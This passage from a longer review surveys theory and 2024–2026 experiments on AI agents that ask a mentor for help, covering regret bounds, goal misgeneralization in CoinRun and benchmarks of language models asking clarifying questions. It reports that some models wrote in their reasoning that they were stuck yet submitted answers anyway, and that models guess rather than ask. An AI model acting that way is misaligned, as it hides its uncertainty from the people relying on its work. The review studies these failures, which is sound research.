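| 10 | 66% | 53% | 39% | 10⁴⁴ |

At one decision per second, 10⁸ steps take about three years and 10¹² take about 32,000 years. Ten dimensions, meaning ten numbers to describe each situation, are very few for a car or a surgical robot. Even with only ten, the agent asks for help on about half the steps in a million-step run and still has no useful limit on its regret.

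The other factors make the bounds worse. In one dimension, with L = 1, d = 5 and σ = 0.1, the regret expression falls below the total available reward only after about 110 million steps. In ten dimensions, doubling the diameter multiplies by 1,024 the number of queries needed to cover the space, and the proof's constant for covering the space is about 1,100 for each action. These are upper limits, and the two-button example shows that the agent can do far better when it visits only a few distinct states. With all other factors again set to 1, keeping both regret and queries at 10% in ten dimensions takes 10²² steps with the paper's settings and still takes about 10²¹ with a smaller ε.

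The guarantee weakens in higher dimensions even without traps. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state MDPs in which the agent can recover from every error. Both theorems rely on similarity between nearby states, and the number of small regions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

Plaut and colleagues suggest that future work could give the agent an initial data set. For a million steps in ten dimensions, ε is about 0.28, and covering the space takes on the order of 285,000 stored answers, even with constants set to 1. If the designer could collect these answers from records of the mentor's past decisions, the mentor would answer fewer questions during the run. But the records would have to include the unfamiliar situations in which the agent most needs help.

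The predictor uses a finite list of policies, called a cover, in place of the infinite policy class. A shorter list, or one that a computer could search without examining every entry, would also greatly reduce computation. It would have much less effect on the number of queries, because the bound on mistakes depends on the list's length only through its logarithm.

For one-dimensional states, the preprint also applies the reduction to the 2024 method that splits an interval into ever smaller buckets. With a threshold policy and a million steps, that method limits the loss in safety to at most 0.004, which the reduction converts into a regret in reward of at most about 4,000.

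### When nearby states call for different actions

The reduction also strengthens the local generalization assumption, which now applies to transitions. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action from a nearby state changes the probability of landing in any set of states by at most L times the distance between the two states.

Suppose a car's state consists of its speed and the danger of the road on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mentor brakes whenever the danger exceeds 0.4. At danger levels of 0.399 and 0.401, driving on and braking may be almost equally safe, so the payoffs of the 2024 model can satisfy local generalization. But the two actions lead to clearly different speeds. If the ranges of possible speeds don't overlap, the probability of landing in one of them changes from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.002, so L must be at least 500. States closer to the threshold require a larger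 L, and no finite value works for all of them.

The assumption can hold if, wherever the mentor switches from one action to another, the two actions have nearly the same effects, or if states that call for different actions are always some distance apart. The two-button world satisfies it with L = 1 because Start, Heaven and Hell are separate points. For the car, a designer could use an encoding that leaves a gap between states where the mentor brakes and states where the mentor drives on. As with the X-ray spots, the designer would have to know in advance where the mentor switches actions.

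### How the claim to be first changed

In the 2025 preprint, Plaut and colleagues claimed the first no-regret guarantee for "general MDPs". They combined the reduction with the 2024 algorithm, which gave regret of order T^(2n/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. In ten dimensions, the 2024 algorithm's query rate falls to 1% only at 10⁸⁴ steps. The final version lowers this to 10⁴⁴ steps, which is a large improvement in theory but makes no practical difference.

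The final version narrows the claim to multichain MDPs with infinitely many states. Kosoy and Maillard's group had each used outside help to prove regret bounds for finite-state MDPs with traps in 2019. The preprint cited both papers, so the change corrects the claim's wording and was not prompted by a new discovery.

Plaut and colleagues argue that infinite state spaces matter because, in a finite one, an agent with a long enough horizon can eventually ask about every state. If regret is measured against the mentor's policy and the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state, an agent in a finite space can achieve zero regret by asking on its first visit to each state and repeating the answer afterwards. It never makes more queries than there are states. Kosoy's 2019 results are harder to obtain than this strategy suggests, because Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy,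 which the mentor need not follow. Neither result implies the other.

Having a finite number of states also helps little in practice when that number is large. A grid with ten values in each of ten dimensions has 10 billion states, so an agent that asked once in each state would still be asking on nearly every step after a million steps. Local generalization lets the agent avoid asking in every state, but in ten dimensions the bound shows only a modest reduction in requests for help.

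Earlier guarantees for large or infinite environments with a mentor, such as those of Cohen and Hutter, compared the agent with its mentor from the agent's current state. Theorem 10 also counts the reward the agent loses by reaching a worse state than the mentor would have. Plaut and colleagues suggest this may be the first proof that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor, while asking for help on a smaller share of steps as the horizon grows, even if it starts without knowing the rewards or transitions and can't start over after a serious mistake. The agent does need a reliable measure of distance and a policy class that contains the mentor's policy.

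### What the theorem leaves out

Plaut and colleagues list full observability as a limitation, along with the need for exact distances and a known policy class. Full observability means that the agent must see everything that matters about its state. If black ice looks the same as a wet road to a car's sensors, the two situations are at distance zero, so whatever the choice of ε, the car will reuse an answer that the mentor gave for a wet road.

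The mentor must also be available at every step and answer before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a real mentor may be absent or slow. An agent that makes 100 decisions per second and asks for help on only 1% of them still needs an answer every second on average, and a car can't stop on a motorway to wait for one.

They suggest studying agents that learn caution from bad but non-catastrophic experiences. For example, someone who survives serious food poisoning may become more careful about food in general. Their model can't represent this, because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It would learn nothing from a near miss on an icy bend, even if its reward for that step were very low.

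In a research agenda, Plaut divides the remaining work into detecting unfamiliar situations and deciding how to act once the agent detects them. Researchers have studied detection widely for tasks such as image classification, but less for agents that act over many steps, where Plaut sees the greatest safety risks. The theorem assumes perfect detection and shows what asking for help can then achieve. Experiments would have to show whether a trained neural network can recognise unfamiliar situations well enough to ask at the right moments.

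## Tests of trained agents that ask for help, 2024–2026

The theorems assume an agent that can tell when a state is unfamiliar and a mentor who answers well and immediately. Since 2024, researchers have tested trained neural networks on the first condition in video games, robots and language models. Most of the agents asked too late, too rarely or about the wrong things. Less evidence exists about mentors, but in a test with human mentors, the replies often left out the fact the agent needed.

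### An agent that ran past the coin

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a game with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 otherwise. The coin was always at the far right of the level in training but could be anywhere in testing, where the agent ignored it and kept heading right. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent has learned a goal that matched the real one only during training. A second network, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor and chose the action whenever the agent asked for help.

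The team first tried five rules based on the agent's probabilities for its possible actions. Under one, the agent asks for help when its most likely action has a probability below some threshold. Across 1,000 levels, the agent earned more with each of the five rules than without help, even when it asked very rarely, and no rule was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

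Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map training observations into a small sphere and treats anything far from its centre as unfamiliar. It barely improved on the first five rules when given the game's images, but did better when given the agent's internal representation of them. Asking at random did about as well as this second version and significantly better than the five rules. They suspect that random asking did well because it brings help early in the level, before the agent has made a mistake.

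They did not penalize questions but compared rules at equal asking rates, where a higher reward also means more reward per question. To see how much the rules could still improve, they trained two more on the test levels with the mentor present. Both earned far more than all the other rules, and more than the mentor playing alone. The one that received the images as input asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation and asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), because it had learned to ask near ledges.

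This suggests that the agent's representation leaves out the coin. If a designer measured distances in that representation, a coin in the middle of a level would barely change them, so the distance rule of Plaut and colleagues wouldn't make the agent ask for help.

Random asking is also a poor defence against traps. In CoinRun, help is useful at many steps, but in the two-button world only the first step matters. An agent that asks on a random 10% of steps chooses a button without help 90% of the time, so it ends up in Hell 45% of the time.

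### Putting a price on help

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in three grid worlds, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent had learned an easier or more familiar version of each task, and the mentor was a program that could do the test version. The agent could hand control to the mentor at any step and take it back later.

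For each step under the mentor's control, the agent lost a fraction α of the mentor's average reward per step. If the mentor averages 0.1 per step and α is 0.4, the agent loses 0.04 for each step of help, so it should ask only if it expects to gain more than that. At α = 1, an agent that always hands over control earns about zero. The final score combined results for several values of α.

The agent had no contact with the mentor before the test, so the researchers chose each rule's settings by simulating the test on the training tasks. In the simulation, a weaker version of the agent asked for help, and the agent itself acted as the mentor. In most environments, these settings worked nearly as well as settings chosen under test conditions. But no method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest methods.

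For comparison, Danesh and colleagues trained near-ideal rules with access to both the mentor and the test tasks. In a box-packing task, the best ordinary rule scored 0.73 and the weakest near-ideal rule scored 0.83, about 14% more. In the other four robot-arm tasks, the weakest near-ideal rule scored 21% to 40% more than the best ordinary rule.

Ordinary rules came close to the ideal in three environments, including LavaGap, a grid world where stepping into lava is fatal. Danesh and colleagues think the lava separates confident moves from uncertain ones unusually clearly. The LavaGap result is encouraging for agents that have to avoid traps, although the grid is small and the agent gets a new episode after each death.

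### Unfamiliar states that go undetected

Rules based on the agent's confidence did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, although only Deep SVDD is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. The comparison used Deep SVDD's default settings and measured reward, not the share of unfamiliar states each method detected.

Tests on robots have given somewhat better results. *Vision-language-action models* turn camera images and instructions into movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) trained a classifier to use changes in such a model's uncertainty over time to decide when the model needs help. The classifier's signals were useful in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and most reliable when the training data had detailed labels. Such labels can only cover situations that somebody has already seen, which is a drawback if the danger is new.

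*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a rule for a language model that can hand a task to a stronger one. The model keeps estimating its chance of success and hands the task over when that seems better. The regret bound depends on *calibration*, which means, for example, that the model should succeed about 80% of the time when it estimates an 80% chance of success. In simulations, the rule failed when calibration was poor. It is not yet known whether the signals from current language models are accurate enough.

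Even a detector that rarely misses an unfamiliar state may not prevent a catastrophe over a long run. For example, if an agent meets 10,000 unfamiliar states and the detector misses 1% of them, the agent acts alone in 100. If acting alone in a missed state causes a catastrophe 1% of the time, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Share of unfamiliar states missed | States missed out of 10,000 | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
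|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 99.996% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1% |

To keep the risk at 1% with a million unfamiliar states, the detector could miss only one in a million. The table also assumes that the detector misses every kind of unfamiliar state at the same rate. A detector that can't represent the coin misses every level with a coin in the wrong place, so its average miss rate on other novelties is a poor guide to its miss rate on those levels.

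### Language models that guess

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted three to five gaps in each of 300 database and software tasks by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. For example, a database question might ask about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied a missing fact only when asked about it.

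| Model | Databases: gaps missed | Databases: needless questions | Software: gaps missed | Software: needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

A question counts as needless if it matched none of the planted gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask. Asking everything at the start wouldn't have helped much, because most gaps became visible only during the work. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps with access to the database and 11% without it.

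Models that noticed a gap in their knowledge did not always ask about it. In 45% of the Opus 4.6 failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The theorems don't account for this behavior because they assume that an agent always asks when its rule requires it.

Newer models score much higher. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, solving 28% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. By late October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80 and GPT-6 Astra at 65. If these are also best-of-three percentages, Muse Wonder found every gap in at least one attempt on about four out of five tasks. But an agent that can't undo its steps gets only one attempt. If attempts are independent, a best-of-three rate of 80% is compatible with a success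 rate of only 41% per attempt.

High scores on this benchmark may not carry over to other settings, because its instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and specify when to ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of 609 questions from all the models, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% concerned neither.

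Agents also ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested each of three models on 100 office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and halfway through Claude's. A question at that point is too late if the agent has already taken an action that can't be undone.

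Search agents have a similar weakness. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, the best of 11 models answered 43.1% of ambiguous research questions correctly without a hint that the questions might be ambiguous, and searching repeatedly often did worse than guessing.

A model can ask for help often without identifying what it is missing. Another benchmark gave models images that they couldn't interpret without help, such as images of hidden objects that a person would have to uncover. According to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*, some models seemed willing to ask but made senseless requests just as readily, such as asking to rewind the video when the task was to recognise a sketch. One model chose the senseless requests 49% of the time and the sensible ones 37% of the time.

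Training can improve these habits. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that matched a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each that didn't, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The trained model missed fewer gaps and asked fewer needless questions on new tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. Without the final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward if its chance of matching a gap is above 25%. That threshold doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do, so a designer worried about catastrophes would need to penalise missed gaps far more heavily.

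### Mentors who leave things out or answer late

In the game experiments, the mentor was a program that answered immediately. For *From Questions to Decisions*, Zhou (2026) collected 79 sessions in which 19 people helped an agent with planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. The people knew facts missing from the agent's records. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, their replies left out the correcting fact 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Benchmarks with simulated users may therefore overstate how well agents that ask for help would do with people.

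The agents missed useful facts partly because their questions were poorly targeted. Zhou also tested four language models with a simulated user adjusted to reply more like the participants. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan, only slightly more than the 32–41% they uncovered of similar facts that made no difference.

Wrong answers are another problem. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated user's answers conflicted with the task. Cases with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the rest, though some of this difference may come from harder tasks. Agents can also misunderstand correct answers, and *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) found that models differed widely in how often they did.

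Help also varies with the person who gives it. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, studied robots that explore tunnels while a remote operator can suggest where to go next. A conventional alarm calls the operator when the robot has moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. They replaced it with a rule, learned from 134 simulated missions, that calls the operator when the robot is unlikely to make progress alone and the operator's help is likely to be useful. They report fewer unnecessary alerts and better results for novice operators, with no loss for experts. But a robot that doesn't ask when help seems useless must sometimes continue alone in states it can't handle.

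Researchers have theorized about delay more than they have measured it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention and must decide whether to search further, continue with other work or ask. Suppose four agents each ask ten questions an hour and every answer takes two minutes. The person would need 80 minutes to answer each hour's questions, so the queue would keep growing. The regret theorems limit how many questions a single agent asks and don't account for how many agents share a mentor.

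These problems violate different assumptions:

| Problem with the mentor | Assumption it violates |
|---|---|
| The reply omits the needed fact | Kosoy, Cohen and Hutter, Plaut and colleagues: every query shows what the mentor would do |
| The answer is wrong and could lead into a trap | Kosoy: the mentor never takes an unsafe action |
| Answers to the same situation vary | Plaut and colleagues: the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state |
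| The answer arrives after the agent has to act | All three: the mentor chooses the action for the current step |

Bad advice alone doesn't necessarily break the bound of Plaut and colleagues, because the bound compares the agent with the same mentor who gave the advice. Cohen and Hutter allow a mentor whose answers vary.

### Agents that keep the answers

Most of these experiments used agents that don't learn while they act. The CoinRun agent carries out the mentor's action but doesn't learn from it, so it will ask again in the same situation, and the number of questions it asks grows in proportion to time. Before their tests, Qwen3 32B and the tunnel robot learned when to ask, but they didn't change during the tests. These experiments can test whether an agent asks at the right moments, but they can't test the claim that an agent needs its mentor less and less over time.

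*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) comes closer to the theory. Its robot can act, ask a question about its instructions or request that a person take over, and the researchers use the takeovers to improve its policy. The robot needed less human intervention than a method in which a person steps in at will, and less than one that asks when several copies of the policy disagree. The researchers tested it in 40 separate trials, each with its own starting position and instructions, so a failure in one trial did not affect the next. Testing Plaut and colleagues' theorem would require one long run without resets, in which the agent keeps the mentor's answers and the researchers count both irreversible errors and questions.
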